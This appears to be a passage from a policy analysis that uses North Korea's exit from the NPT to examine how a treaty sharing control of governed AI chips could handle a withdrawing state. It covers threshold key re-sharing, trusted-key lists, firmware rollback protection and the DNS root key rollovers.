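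North Korea kept the reactor, the plant for separating plutonium, the fuel and roughly 8,000 used fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. Du Preez and Potter wrote in April 2003 that it had already restarted the reactor and had reportedly begun moving rods towards the separation plant. North Korea said at the time that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but it tested one three and a half years later.

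North Korea expelled the inspectors more than three months before the safeguards agreement could have lapsed under Article 26, when it plainly had no right to, so Article 26 did not cause their removal. An agreement that survived withdrawal would not have brought them back, but North Korea could not have argued that it no longer had to accept inspections, and the Security Council would have had a continuing breach to act on if it was willing. Inspectors did return between 2007 and 2009 under a special arrangement during disarmament talks, but they left when North Korea told them to.

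Recovering what other countries had supplied would not have helped much either. The Soviet Union had provided a small research reactor and trained North Korean engineers. But Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the fuel rods used for plutonium came from a reactor North Korea had copied from a published British design, and that the uranium probably came largely from its own mines.

### The Security Council waits for a test

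In 1993, four of the UN Security Council's five permanent members and a majority of the others appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander report that China would not agree, so the Council called on North Korea to admit inspectors but did not require it to. North Korea refused, and the Council did nothing further.

The IAEA's board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003, two months before the date usually given for the country's exit from the treaty. China and Russia objected to the Council getting involved at all. On 8 April China held up a statement criticising North Korea, saying the statement would complicate diplomacy. The Council finally met on the issue on 9 April, the last day of the notice period. Its president told reporters that members had expressed concern and would follow developments.

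China's resistance was one of several causes of the Council's inaction. According to du Preez and Potter, the United States helped put the subject on the agenda before the deadline but did not press for action. The Council was badly split over the war in Iraq, and Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT, held a temporary seat. North Korea had also said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council had three months, a reasonable time to negotiate a response, but used almost all of it deciding whether to meet.

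North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The UN Security Council had taken no formal action since the withdrawal, apart from a resolution in July 2006 about missile launches. Five days after the test, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions, including a ban on trade in major weapons and in goods for nuclear and missile programmes. The resolution also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, and ordered it to comply with the obligations of an NPT party and the terms of its old safeguards agreement.

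The Security Council's wording avoided the question of whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty by creating a separate duty under the UN Charter to act like one. This was good legal drafting, and the Council could have adopted it in January 2003, when the plutonium was still in the fuel rods. By October 2006 North Korea had a working nuclear device, and it carried out five more tests over the next eleven years while the Council tightened sanctions.

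### Repairs that nobody adopted

Most proposals since 2003 accept that a state may leave the NPT and try to change what happens when it does. Bunn and Timerbaev recommended two changes. If the other parties could not persuade a state to stay, the Security Council would consider whether its withdrawal was a threat to peace and how to respond. Facilities that the state had acquired for peaceful purposes as a member would stay under IAEA safeguards after it left. They argued that the second rule follows from the treaty, which lets members export nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. The European Union had taken a similar position before the 2005 review conference.

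A panel of former world leaders appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed that inspectors check any state's compliance with the treaty as soon as it gave notice of withdrawal. In North Korea's case, inspectors would have had to return in January 2003. The panel did not explain how they would get in if the state refused, except that the Security Council could order it to admit them.

Bunn and Rhinelander favoured a stronger plan, drawn up by experts brought together by Stanford and Princeton universities. The Council would declare in advance that leaving the NPT to make weapons from material acquired as a member was a threat to peace, and would be prepared to authorise increasingly severe measures. Unlike a rule about inspections, this plan would have attached penalties to withdrawal itself.

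The 2005 conference adopted none of these ideas and could not agree on any substantive conclusion. The United States had proposed that the Council meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal, but it also told the conference that withdrawal was a sovereign right. Bunn and Timerbaev considered that position inconsistent with what American negotiators had said in the 1960s.

In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations. It encouraged suppliers to secure a right to take back their exports and urged them to make permanent safeguards a condition of supply. Ford calls the resolution non-binding and the sole exception to a record of complete inaction. The resolution would have changed little in 2003, because the Council met before North Korea's notice expired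 but could not agree on what to do next.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea withdrew, tried to deal with exactly that failure. In a 2020 paper that Ford summarises, Goldschmidt proposed that the Council adopt a binding "generic" resolution, meaning one that applied to any state and did not wait for a particular crisis. It would have several effects:

- **After a finding of non-compliance,** the IAEA would automatically gain wider inspection powers. In North Korea's case this could have happened in 1993, ten years before the exit.
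- **On notice of withdrawal,** the Council would already have classed the announcement as a threat to peace, which is the legal step it must take before it can impose sanctions. In a milder version, this would apply only to states that the IAEA had already found in violation.
- **After exit,** sensitive plants would remain under "irreversible" safeguards, and the state could not use previously safeguarded material or facilities for weapons.

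Goldschmidt also wanted the main exporting countries to refuse nuclear supplies to any state that had not accepted irreversible safeguards. Members of the Council might agree on a generic resolution while they do not know whose ally it will affect first. But the Council would still have to vote on sanctions in each case, and a patron could protect a departing state at that stage. The permanent members would also have to adopt the resolution itself, which they have not done.

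Ford gives several reasons for this. Russia and China are relaxed about proliferation that mainly troubles the United States and its allies, and do not want withdrawal to become too hard for states such as Iran. This is a former American official's view of two rivals, but their behaviour in the Council broadly fits it. Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, think the NPT is already unfair to those without nuclear weapons and will not accept anything that makes it harder to leave. Ford also sees a principled objection to changing the terms of a treaty that states ratified with an exit clause. A state that had lost its allies and faced invasion might have a good reason to withdraw.

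Withdrawal was still on the agenda in the latest review cycle. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by the Vienna Group of Ten (which has eleven members, including Australia, Canada and Sweden), listed "discouraging withdrawal" among its subjects. A United Nations notice included measures on withdrawal among the topics for the 2026 conference. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had.

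At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the main deadlock was between the United States and Iran, over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The first draft expressed concern about North Korea's weapons, but by the last draft the president of the conference had removed every reference to the country, apparently because of Russian objections (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia's stated reason was that "this issue is closed", and that Iran supported this position. South Korea's delegate regretted that the text could not carry even a simple message about North Korea. The next review conference is in 2031.

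### The same events with governed chips

Suppose the treaty had covered AI chips instead of plutonium, and a state in North Korea's position was one of five key holders (state E in the earlier example). Its chips need a new signature every three months. It takes the same steps as North Korea on the same dates.

In December 2002 E breaks the seals and expels the inspectors. The seals and cameras in North Korea could record what it did, but they could not stop it. With governed chips, the remaining parties could respond without getting back into the building, by refusing the next renewal. Even a chip that E had renewed on 31 December would lose its authorisation by the end of March 2003, before the date commonly given for the exit. This is the clearest failure that a shared key could prevent. Preventing it depends on the hardware resisting tampering and on E being unable to renew its chips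 alone, as it could if one signature were enough.

Stopping North Korea in the Security Council needed nine votes and no veto, so disagreement left it free to continue. With expiring chip authorisations, disagreement among the other parties would work against E, because E would need fresh signatures to continue. A state that wanted to protect E would have to sign for it openly, which is a bigger step than holding up a Security Council statement.

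But that protection might not be hard to find. Under a 3-of-5 rule, E needs two partners, and in 2003 two permanent members of the Security Council preferred negotiation to pressure. If both had held keys, they and E could have kept E's chips running lawfully and indefinitely. With a shared key, machines enforce the voting rule, but the voters would still have to agree on new rules, a new trusted-key list or a re-sharing.

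Uncertainty about membership would be much harder to manage in chip custody. Diplomats could keep North Korea's name plate behind a desk for years because nothing else depended on where it was. A governed chip checks each signature against a trusted-key list, and E's key must be either on that list or off it. If the remaining parties disagreed about whether E had left, some might sign renewals that others considered illegal. If they could not agree to remove E's key, it would still count towards the threshold, even if lawyers considered E to have left. The NPT names no body to declare the date of a party's exit and has no rule for that party's rights while the exit is disputed. A custody treaty needs both, and the rule must cover E's signing rights.

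A suspended notice would be dangerous in a custody arrangement too. Suppose the remaining parties spent the spring of 1993 preparing to re-share the key without E, and E then suspended its notice on the last day. They would probably stop preparing, since E was staying. If E could later count the days already used, it could leave in 2003 with a working key share and one day's warning, which might not be enough even to gather the other holders for a re-sharing. Drafters can prevent this fairly easily by specifying in the treaty that a state may cancel its notice but not pause it, and that any later notice starts the full period again.

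The clearest difference between the two cases is the material itself. Plutonium stays usable in weapons without anyone's permission, and for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. A small amount is also enough for a weapon. Before 2003, many experts believed that North Korea had already separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. An AI chip may need a new signature every few months to keep working, and newer chips overtake it within a few years. Developing a frontier model also takes thousands of chips working together. A few diverted chips would therefore matter less than a few diverted kilograms of plutonium, at least while dangerous AI development still needs large data centres.

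That advantage applies only to governed chips. North Korea built its own reactor, mined its own uranium and, according to American officials, worked secretly on enrichment while inspectors watched the frozen plutonium plants. A state could similarly make ungoverned chips or hide older ones, and a shared key would have no effect on those.

The time to respond would also be shorter. When North Korea left, every other member's reactors kept working, so the Council was able to wait, though doing so was unwise. Key holders who needed E's signature for their own renewals would have at most three months before their chips began to stop working.

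## Removing the departing state's key share

A treaty can require a departing state to return its key share, but the remaining parties could never be sure that it had. A key share is only a large number, so the state could return the smartcard that held it and keep a copy. The remaining parties therefore have to assume that the state will keep its share permanently, and find a way to make the share useless.

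Re-sharing removes the departing state's key share, because old shares cannot be combined with new ones. The public key stays the same, so governed chips need no update.

This is an advantage over giving each state its own signing key. *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) points out that whoever checks separate signatures needs a current list of signers, and that a checker who has missed several changes needs a chain of certificates that grows with each one. A governed chip stored in a warehouse for three years would be in that position. *Dynamic-FROST* (Cimatti, De Sclavis et al., 2025) makes a similar point about blockchains, where a new public key would force every participant to upgrade.

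### How re-sharing works

Most schemes for splitting a key build on a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. The secret is a random curve's value at zero, and each share is the curve's value at a point assigned to one holder. If two shares are needed to recover the secret, the curve is a straight line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single share leaves every possible secret equally possible. A threshold of three shares uses a parabola, and higher thresholds use higher-degree polynomials.

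Holders who meet the threshold can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a known weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which positions take part. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, used this to move a secret to new holders. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, give a recent version with stronger checks, which runs roughly as follows:

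1. A group of old holders, at least as many as the threshold, agrees to take part. Each multiplies its share by its weight. The weighted shares add up to the secret, but nobody adds them.
2. Each old holder treats its weighted share as a small secret of its own and splits it with a fresh random curve. It sends one piece privately to each new holder.
3. Each old holder publishes commitments, which fix the numbers it used without revealing them. It also publishes a proof that the number it split was its real weighted share.
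4. Each new holder checks its pieces against the commitments and adds them up. The total is its new share.
5. The new holders confirm that the new shares are valid, and the old holders then erase the old ones.

The departing state does not have to take part if enough of the others do. The new group can also have a different size and threshold.

The proof in step 3 guards against sabotage. An old holder could split an unrelated number instead of its share, and the pieces would still agree with one another. The new shares would then belong to a signing key that no chip recognises, and the real key would be lost once the others had erased their old shares. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (Wong and Wing, 2001) added checks to Desmedt and Jajodia's method and showed that testing the pieces alone does not guarantee valid shares. In Sharma and Srivastava's protocol, the holders also sign their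 messages, so the others can prove who sent a bad piece. Governments would probably value that as much as the cryptography, because a state that accuses another of sabotage needs evidence that third countries can check.

### A worked example

Suppose A, B and C hold a 2-of-3 key. The arithmetic is modulo 31, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 30, as hours do on a clock. (A real system would typically use a prime of about 77 digits.) The secret signing key is 7, and the line is 7 + 5x. A, B and C are at positions 1, 2 and 3, so their shares are 12, 17 and 22.

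Any two of them could find the secret by extending the line through their shares back to zero. A and B would double A's share and subtract B's, which gives 24 − 17 = 7.

C now leaves, and a new member, D, takes over position 3. A's weighted share is 24. B's is −17, which equals 14 modulo 31. A picks the number 3 at random and splits its weighted share with the line 24 + 3x. B picks 8 and uses 14 + 8x.

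| | Piece for A (position 1) | Piece for B (position 2) | Piece for D (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 27 | 30 | 2 |
| From B | 22 | 30 | 7 |
| New share (the sum) | 18 | 29 | 9 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 11x, which has the same value at zero as the old line. A and B can still sign, because 2 × 18 − 29 = 7. The slope of 11 is the sum of A's 3 and B's 8, so neither could have predicted it alone. A learns nothing useful from the 22 it receives from B, because any other weighted share could also have produced 22 with a different slope.

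C still has its old share, 22. Suppose A later decides to help C but has only its new share, 18. A line through 18 at position 1 and 22 at position 3 rises by 2 per step, so its value at zero is 16, which is the wrong key. But if A never erased its old share, 12, the line rises by 5 per step and its value at zero is 7, the correct key. C and A can then sign anything, and neither B nor D can stop them.

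### Who has to erase what

So whether C has really gone depends on what the remaining parties do. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares*, a tutorial on a widely used threshold signature scheme called FROST, also warns that re-sharing never revokes an old share. It only leaves the removed holder with no other old shares to combine with its own, provided the others delete theirs.

Desmedt and Jajodia worked out that if n holders share a key with threshold t, it is enough for n − t + 1 of them to erase their old shares and the pieces they sent out, because at most t − 1 old shares then survive. The departing state will presumably not be one of them, so after a single departure from a 3-of-5 key, three of the four remaining parties must erase. A 4-of-5 key needs only two of the four to erase, and a 5-of-5 key needs only one. In the 2-of-3 example, both A and B had to. High thresholds therefore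 make a removal harder to carry out but more secure once it has happened.

This margin shrinks as more states leave. Suppose the parties to a 3-of-5 key remove E, and D leaves two years later, having secretly kept the share it held while E was a party. D and E then need only one more share from that period to reconstruct the key. A state that expects to leave therefore has a reason to keep every share it has held.

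The victims might never find out. The public key has not changed, so a signature made from old shares is still valid, and it does not show who took part in signing. E could use it to renew the chips in its own data centres without anyone outside the country seeing the file. Only replacing the public key inside the chips would rule this out, and that is slower.

No state can prove that it has deleted its old key share, which is just a number. Some would also have innocent reasons to keep old shares, such as insurance against faulty new ones. The timing makes this worse, because Sharma and Srivastava have the holders erase their old shares only after the new group has accepted its own. Erasing them earlier could destroy the key if the handover failed. The old shares remain in use until then, and a cautious government could always find a reason to delay erasing them.

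The best safeguard against a departing state keeping its key share is probably to hold all the shares in tamper-resistant modules that several states have inspected. Each module would generate its share internally, never export it, and delete it in front of witnesses. States would then have to trust the module's design instead of each other's word, which seems an improvement. But a national laboratory that could extract secrets from a governed chip could probably extract a key share too. The inspections would also have to begin with the first set of shares, because a state that copied its share in the first year would still have the copy. After the first re-sharing, though, it could use that copy only with other shares from that first set.

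### When several states leave

The same arithmetic applies when k states leave a t-of-n key together. The remaining parties can no longer sign if k is greater than n − t, and the leavers can sign by themselves if k is at least t. The table shows the results for five states before any re-sharing, assuming each side acts as a bloc.

| States that leave | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
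| 1 | the other four can sign | the other four can sign | neither side can sign |
| 2 | the other three can sign | neither side can sign | neither side can sign |
| 3 | the leavers can sign | neither side can sign | neither side can sign |
| 4 | the leavers can sign | the leavers can sign | neither side can sign |

Re-sharing a key requires as many of the old holders as signing does, so the remaining parties have to remove a departing state's share while enough of them are left to sign. If a key needed four of its five holders to sign and two states left a week apart, it would become unusable if the four holders remaining after the first departure had not finished re-sharing before the second.

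Under a 3-of-5 rule, three states that withdraw together still hold enough shares to sign with the key. They could re-share it among themselves and keep signing instructions for chips in all five countries. The chips would accept those instructions because they cannot detect which states have left the treaty. The two remaining states would still be the legal parties, but they would have too few shares to sign anything.

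A threshold of half the members or fewer could also let departing and remaining states sign conflicting rules. With a 2-of-5 key, two departing states could sign one set of rules and the remaining three could sign another, and chips would accept both. This alone is reason for a custody treaty to keep its threshold above half.

Each removal also changes the balance among the remaining parties. If the parties to a 3-of-5 key drop E and keep the threshold at three, they have a 3-of-4 key, which two refusals can block instead of three. A 4-of-5 key becomes 4-of-4, and the next state to leave can freeze it. To avoid this, the remaining parties have to lower the threshold or admit a replacement in the same re-sharing. Either may be hard to agree on, since a state that has just acquired a veto will be reluctant to give it up.

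### Unanimous keys

A single departing state can block use of a 5-of-5 key, and the other four cannot re-share the key without its help. Sharma and Srivastava's protocol has the same limit. It can expel a misbehaving holder and try again, but it must stop once fewer holders than the threshold remain. Its guarantee of recovery assumes at least twice as many holders as the threshold, so five states are far too few for a threshold of four or five.

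No way of splitting the key removes this difficulty. Any set of shares that lets A, B, C and D sign without E after it leaves also lets them sign over its objection while it is still a member, unless a safeguard outside the key prevents this. The members must therefore choose between a true veto for each state and a key that still works after any one state leaves, or add an outside safeguard. They must arrange any of these options while all five still cooperate.

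**A backup sharing** is the most direct remedy. The five states split the same signing key a second time, with a threshold of four, and promise to use the backup shares only if a member leaves. If E left, the other four could use them to sign or to re-share the key among themselves. But any four states could do this at any time, so each state's veto would rest on a promise. A government that insisted on a veto because it feared the other four acting together would see this problem immediately.

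Cimatti and colleagues observe that lowering a threshold by one is essentially the same as creating one more share and showing it to everyone. In a milder version, the states could create a sixth share but give it only to a custodian, keeping the threshold at five. The custodian could do nothing alone but would have a casting vote whenever four states agreed. The states would need to trust it much less than a neutral body holding the whole key, but somebody could still bribe, threaten or rob it. If E obtained the sixth share, E would need three partners instead of four to sign.

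Under **scheduled re-sharing**, the holders replace their shares at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, whether or not anyone is leaving. This protects against a state that quietly steals other members' shares before announcing its exit, since shares stolen in different periods do not combine. Regular practice would also make a real removal less likely to go wrong, and if a state stopped attending, the others would have an early warning.

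However, scheduled re-sharing does not unfreeze a unanimous key. If E leaves between two rounds, it still has a current share, and the next round cannot go ahead without that share. Each round also gives a discontented member a chance to withhold its cooperation, and risks damaging the key or revealing that somebody has not erased an old share. The benefits seem worth these risks for 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 keys, but for a 5-of-5 key, scheduled re-sharing is useful mainly as a precaution against theft.

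**Re-sharing triggered by notice** is the only one of the three that preserves the veto until a state decides to leave. The treaty would require the departing state to help transfer the key to the remaining states within, say, 30 days of its notice. *An Efficient Method for Realizing Contractions of Access Structures in Cloud Storage* (Feng and Zhang, 2023) describes an efficient way to do something similar for data stored on several servers. The closing server sends its share to every other server, and each combines it with its own share. The remaining servers do not have to communicate with one another.

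Having E give its share to the other four parties works well with a 5-of-5 key, which becomes a 4-of-4 key. E may keep a copy of its share, but the other four have it too, and signing still needs all of them. They could detect a false share in a scheme such as FROST, where each share has a public counterpart to check it against. The method is less suitable for lower thresholds. If E gave its share to the other parties of a 3-of-5 key, any two of them could sign, so they would need a full re-sharing instead.

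But all of this depends on E's goodwill. A state planning a breakout would have every reason to keep its veto and to stop signing without giving notice, so the trigger works best when a state leaves on good terms and the remaining parties need it least.

A combination seems better than any of these alone. The members could adopt Aarne and Petrie's split between new rules and renewals, with a unanimous key for new rules and a separate key with a threshold of three or four for renewals. If E left, the others could not change the rules without its share, but they could re-share the renewal key among themselves and keep their chips running. They would have to do so promptly, because until then E would need only two or three partners to renew its own chips. The unanimous key would remain a problem for as long as the chips trusted it, though a less urgent one.

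### From renewing shares to changing holders

Re-sharing is much older than the idea of sharing control of AI chips. With Shamir's original method, shares stayed the same for as long as the secret did, so an attacker could collect them one at a time. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed renewing the shares periodically. The holders add a random curve whose value at zero is zero, which changes every share but not the secret. An attacker then has to collect enough shares within one period.

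That method assumed a fixed group of holders. The others can exclude a member by renewing their shares and sending that member nothing, but they cannot add new holders or change the threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia showed how to do both in 1997. One of their examples was the United Nations, whose membership had grown several times over, so a threshold of just over half had to grow with it. Schultz later gave a practical protocol for changing both the group and the threshold that works even when messages arrive arbitrarily late. Late messages are less of a problem for five governments, which can meet in one room, than for servers on the internet.

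Schultz also warned that a naive transfer can expose the secret if dishonest members of the old and new groups work together. In shared custody, this could happen if E left and its ally took its place. A sound protocol keeps the two sets of shares independent, so that E's old share and its ally's new one cannot be used together as two shares of the same set.

More recently, Cimatti and colleagues applied these ideas to signatures by combining FROST with an earlier protocol for changing holders. They proved that outsiders still cannot forge signatures, but their method requires t − 1 to be less than half of n. With five holders, the threshold can be at most three, which rules out the 4-of-5 and 5-of-5 arrangements that a major power would probably demand. Desmedt and Jajodia's basic method has no such limit, but it assumes that participating holders follow the instructions.

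Existing software can already do some of this. *Refresh Shares*, a page in the documentation for the FROST library frost-core, lists removing participants from a group as one of two purposes of refreshing shares. However, Blockchain Commons advises treating such features as experimental until specialists have fully reviewed their security. FROST also relies on a type of signature that a large quantum computer could forge, which matters for chips that may run for years. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes a threshold version of a standard signature designed to resist quantum computers, with periodic renewal of the holders' shares. Sharma and Srivastava's protocol is also designed to resist quantum computers and covers changes of membership, but it computes a secret function on private data and does not produce signatures.

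The mathematics of removing a holder is therefore well developed, and with five holders it takes little computation. A custody treaty might want a quantum-resistant signature scheme with a high threshold, changing membership and protection against dishonest governments. Nobody seems to have built that combination, but doing so looks like a few years of engineering and review more than a research problem. Better cryptography will not solve the erasure problem, because it cannot show whether a government has kept a copy of its old share.

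### The internet's root key and Galileo

The closest working example of replacing key holders comes from the root key of the internet's domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Computers around the world store the public half of this key and use it to check that the system's answers are genuine. Replacing the key is a large undertaking, so the operators need to be able to replace the key holders without changing the key.

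Two groups of volunteers are involved. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) describes 14 "cryptographic officers" who serve at two sites on opposite sides of the United States and meet roughly every quarter to sign. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, normal use takes three of the seven officers at a site, and recovering the key from its backup takes five of a separate group of seven recovery key share holders.

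The officers hold no part of the key. Their smartcards only unlock the secure modules that contain it, according to a 2010 post on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators. Each recovery holder keeps a card with part of the modules' internal encryption key in a tamper-evident bag, inside a bank deposit box that the holder controls.

On 25 April 2024 the operators replaced two of the seven recovery holders at a ceremony in Virginia and reissued the holders' credentials, according to the objectives listed in *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) by IANA, the body that coordinates the root. They broadcast the ceremony live. If those two holders had disappeared without being replaced, the other five would have been just enough to recover the key. The parties to a custody treaty should also replace holders while they still have some to spare.

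The operators also plan for holders who cannot or will not take part. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has one procedure for a lost key when the recovery holders are available and another for when they are not. A custody treaty needs both kinds of plan before any state signs it.

This is a limited precedent for states. The recovery holders are private individuals with little to gain from keeping an old card, and they guard a backup that the operators hope never to use. If one refused to cooperate, normal signing would continue. A departing state could gain a great deal by keeping its share, which might be needed for everyday renewals. The root key does show that an organisation can replace share holders publicly and routinely, at least when they are willing to go.

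Britain's exit from the European Union is an example of an unwilling departure. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for users authorised by governments. In 2018, when Britain had given notice but was still a member, the EU began excluding British companies, which had helped build Galileo, from the system's security work. Britain had no access to the encrypted service after the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, though British phones still receive the open signal. The British government considered building its own satellite navigation system but dropped the plan in 2020.

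The EU could cut Britain off from Galileo's encrypted service without recalling anything, because the operator of such a service can change its keys and withhold the new ones from former members. Britain could not stop the service for the remaining countries, because it used Galileo's keys but held no share that the others needed. A member of a custody arrangement would be both a user and a key holder. If it left, the remaining parties could cut off its chips as easily as the EU cut off Britain only if they could still reach the threshold without its share.

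## How chips respond when keys change or signatures stop

Re-sharing a split key is not always enough to remove a departing state. Several governments may have kept enough old shares to rebuild the key together, or each state may have its own key on the chips' trusted-key list. In either case, the remaining parties have to change the list. They must get a new file to every governed chip, and the chips' owners must install it.

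### Replacing the trusted-key list

Suppose five states, A to E, each hold a separate key, and the chips require signatures from any three to install an update. After E gives notice of withdrawal, A, B and C write and sign a firmware update that lists only the keys of A to D as valid. Each chip finds three valid signatures from its current list, installs the update, and from then on ignores anything E signs. Petrie and Aarne would let the required number of signatures vary with the type of update. Changes to the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. A change of members would presumably need a supermajority.

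Under a 5-of-5 rule, the update that removes E needs E's own signature, so E can veto its removal.

Some designs would not let the list change. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip, and suggests that they could later require approval from several independent parties. But as Ansari describes the design, the manufacturer writes the public keys permanently into the chip's memory. Re-sharing would then be the only way to remove a state.

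Other designs make the list too easy to change. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that could run on existing chips. It stores the regulator's public key in firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer could replace the list without asking any key holder. Other governments would probably not accept this if the manufacturer were Nvidia, which the US government can put under legal pressure. In a custody arrangement, the chip would have to check the members' signatures on the firmware as well as the manufacturer's.

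A new list also affects only the chips that install it, and E has no reason to install an update that removes its key. E's chips would keep the old list, on which all five old keys remain valid. Replacing the list therefore protects the remaining parties' chips from E, but only expiring authorisations can stop E's own chips. The remaining parties should also destroy their old keys, because otherwise two of them could join E in signing renewals that E's chips would accept.

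If E had obtained an entire signing key, expiry would not work either, because E could renew its own chips indefinitely. The members could limit the damage by using separate keys for renewals and for changes to the list, and by giving the renewal key an end date that the chips enforce. A stolen renewal key would then work only until that date.

### Successor lists signed in advance

The members can prepare for a veto while they are still cooperating. When they set up the chips, all five could sign five extra updates, each dropping a different member. If E left, the other four would release the update that drops E, which E would already have signed.

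The difficulty is controlling when A, B, C and D may use the successor list. The chips could require fresh signatures from all four before installing it, so that no single state could remove E. But the four could still expel E together whenever they liked, just as they could with a backup sharing of a split key. A chip cannot detect whether E has given notice under a treaty, so it needs some other trigger.

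A treaty could require states to give notice of withdrawal by signing a short file with their own key. Chips would refuse the successor list without that file. E would keep its veto until it chose to leave, but the method would fail if E stopped signing.

To cover that case, chips could accept four signatures once 60 days had passed since the last file that all five had signed. This timeout would have to be shorter than the authorisation lifetime, or the chips would lock before the four could act. It is one answer to the problem of an unresponsive signatory, which Ansari lists as open. However, files reach a chip through its owner, so four states could withhold files signed by E from their own chips until the timeout passed. E's veto would then only delay them by 60 days.

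The timeout seems the better trigger, because a state planning a breakout is unlikely to sign a notice file first. However, a major power that insists on a permanent veto would probably reject the timeout.

### Preventing a return to old firmware

Once a chip has the new list, its owner must not be able to reinstall the old one. The usual protection is a counter in the chip that can only go up, and the chip rejects any firmware with a version number below it. According to Petrie, Nvidia's documentation for the H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, already describes signature checks on firmware, rollback protection and key revocation.

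Until a chip's counter rises, the chip will accept any signed release above the old value, including one with a known security flaw. A state that expected to leave could therefore keep some chips on a flawed version. To confirm that the counter has risen, Petrie suggests asking owners for an attestation, a report signed by the chip that shows its counter.

Aarne and Petrie warn that if chips cannot return to older firmware, a state could secretly delay an update until everyone else had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware then stops when it needs its next licence, so an owner can delay an update for at most one authorisation lifetime.

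Rollback protection also makes successor lists harder to maintain. If the members sign a list as version 10 and the chips later move to version 14, the chips will reject it. The members would need to sign a new set of lists with every ordinary update, or give the lists a separate version counter. Signing a new set each time would also provide an early warning if a state refused to sign the list that removes it.

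### The internet's root key

The best measured evidence on replacing a trusted key in deployed equipment comes from the root key of the domain name system. Its operators have replaced the key twice, and have also replaced some of the people who guard its backup. Replacing the key required changes to resolvers, the servers that look up internet names for users and check the signatures on the answers.

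To introduce a new key, operators first publish it in a set signed by the current key, according to slides published by DNS-OARC, an association of domain name operators. Later they switch to signing with the new key, mark the old one as revoked, and then remove it. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the rule that a resolver must wait at least 30 days before trusting a new key it has seen.

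The operators planned the first change for October 2017. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that a new reporting feature gave confusing data on which resolvers had the new key. The operators postponed the change for a year while they investigated and contacted people whose resolvers seemed unprepared.

They made the change on 11 October 2018. Three days later, ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover update* (2018) recorded fewer than ten reports of problems and two outages that might be related. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported nothing close to the level of disruption at which the operators would have reversed the change. More than two weeks after the change, ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) reported only a handful of resolvers known to have had problems, all of which had apparently recovered.

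The second change took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of effects on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry. The operators intend to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

So a trusted key can be replaced across a huge number of independently owned machines with little disruption, but these changes were slow. The operators published the second key 21 months before they first signed with it, which is longer than the notice period in any of the AI treaty drafts. The one-year postponement of the first change would have used up an entire twelve-month notice period. The second change also came years later than planned, partly because the pandemic disrupted the signing ceremonies. The trusted representatives who attend them could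 not travel, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a network operators' group.

Caution accounts for much of the 21 months. Wessels and Arends show that most reporting resolvers trusted the new key soon after the 30-day wait, but in both changes adoption passed 95% only after about 500 days. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still list the original key, which the operators revoked in 2019.

Governed chips could change keys faster, because a chip that ignored the update would soon stop working. But if 5% of a million chips missed the deadline, 50,000 would lock, possibly including some in hospitals or power companies. The parties would need a way to unlock them that E could not use.

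A more basic limit of the comparison is that a departing state would keep the old list on purpose, whereas the resolvers that kept an old key were mostly neglected or badly configured, and their owners had nothing to gain from keeping it. The method also uses the old key to introduce the new one, so it works only if enough of the old key's holders cooperate.

### When an authorisation runs out

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each update sets how long it stays authorised, and a clock on the chip tracks the time. The first versions might last only a month so that the members could fix bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer. When the authorisation expires, the chip locks or falls back to baseline rules.

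Aarne and Petrie compare baseline rules to a bill of rights, because they guarantee every owner some computing that no later vote can take away. A departing state that lost a signature would then lose frontier AI development, but not necessarily the systems that run its businesses and public services. That makes leaving less frightening and reduces what either side can threaten.

The level is difficult to choose. Petrie and Aarne note that generous baseline rules would weaken the controls, while very strict ones would be almost the same as locking the chip. Ansari mentions a proposal to run unlicensed chips at 1% of their normal performance. Under that rule, a country with 100,000 lapsed chips would still have the raw computing power of 1,000 chips running at full performance, though it would be hard to use efficiently for one large task. The members also could not repair a flaw in the baseline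 rules unless the chips' owners cooperated, and a departing state would have little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rules to be too difficult for early versions of the technology, so the first governed chips would probably just lock.

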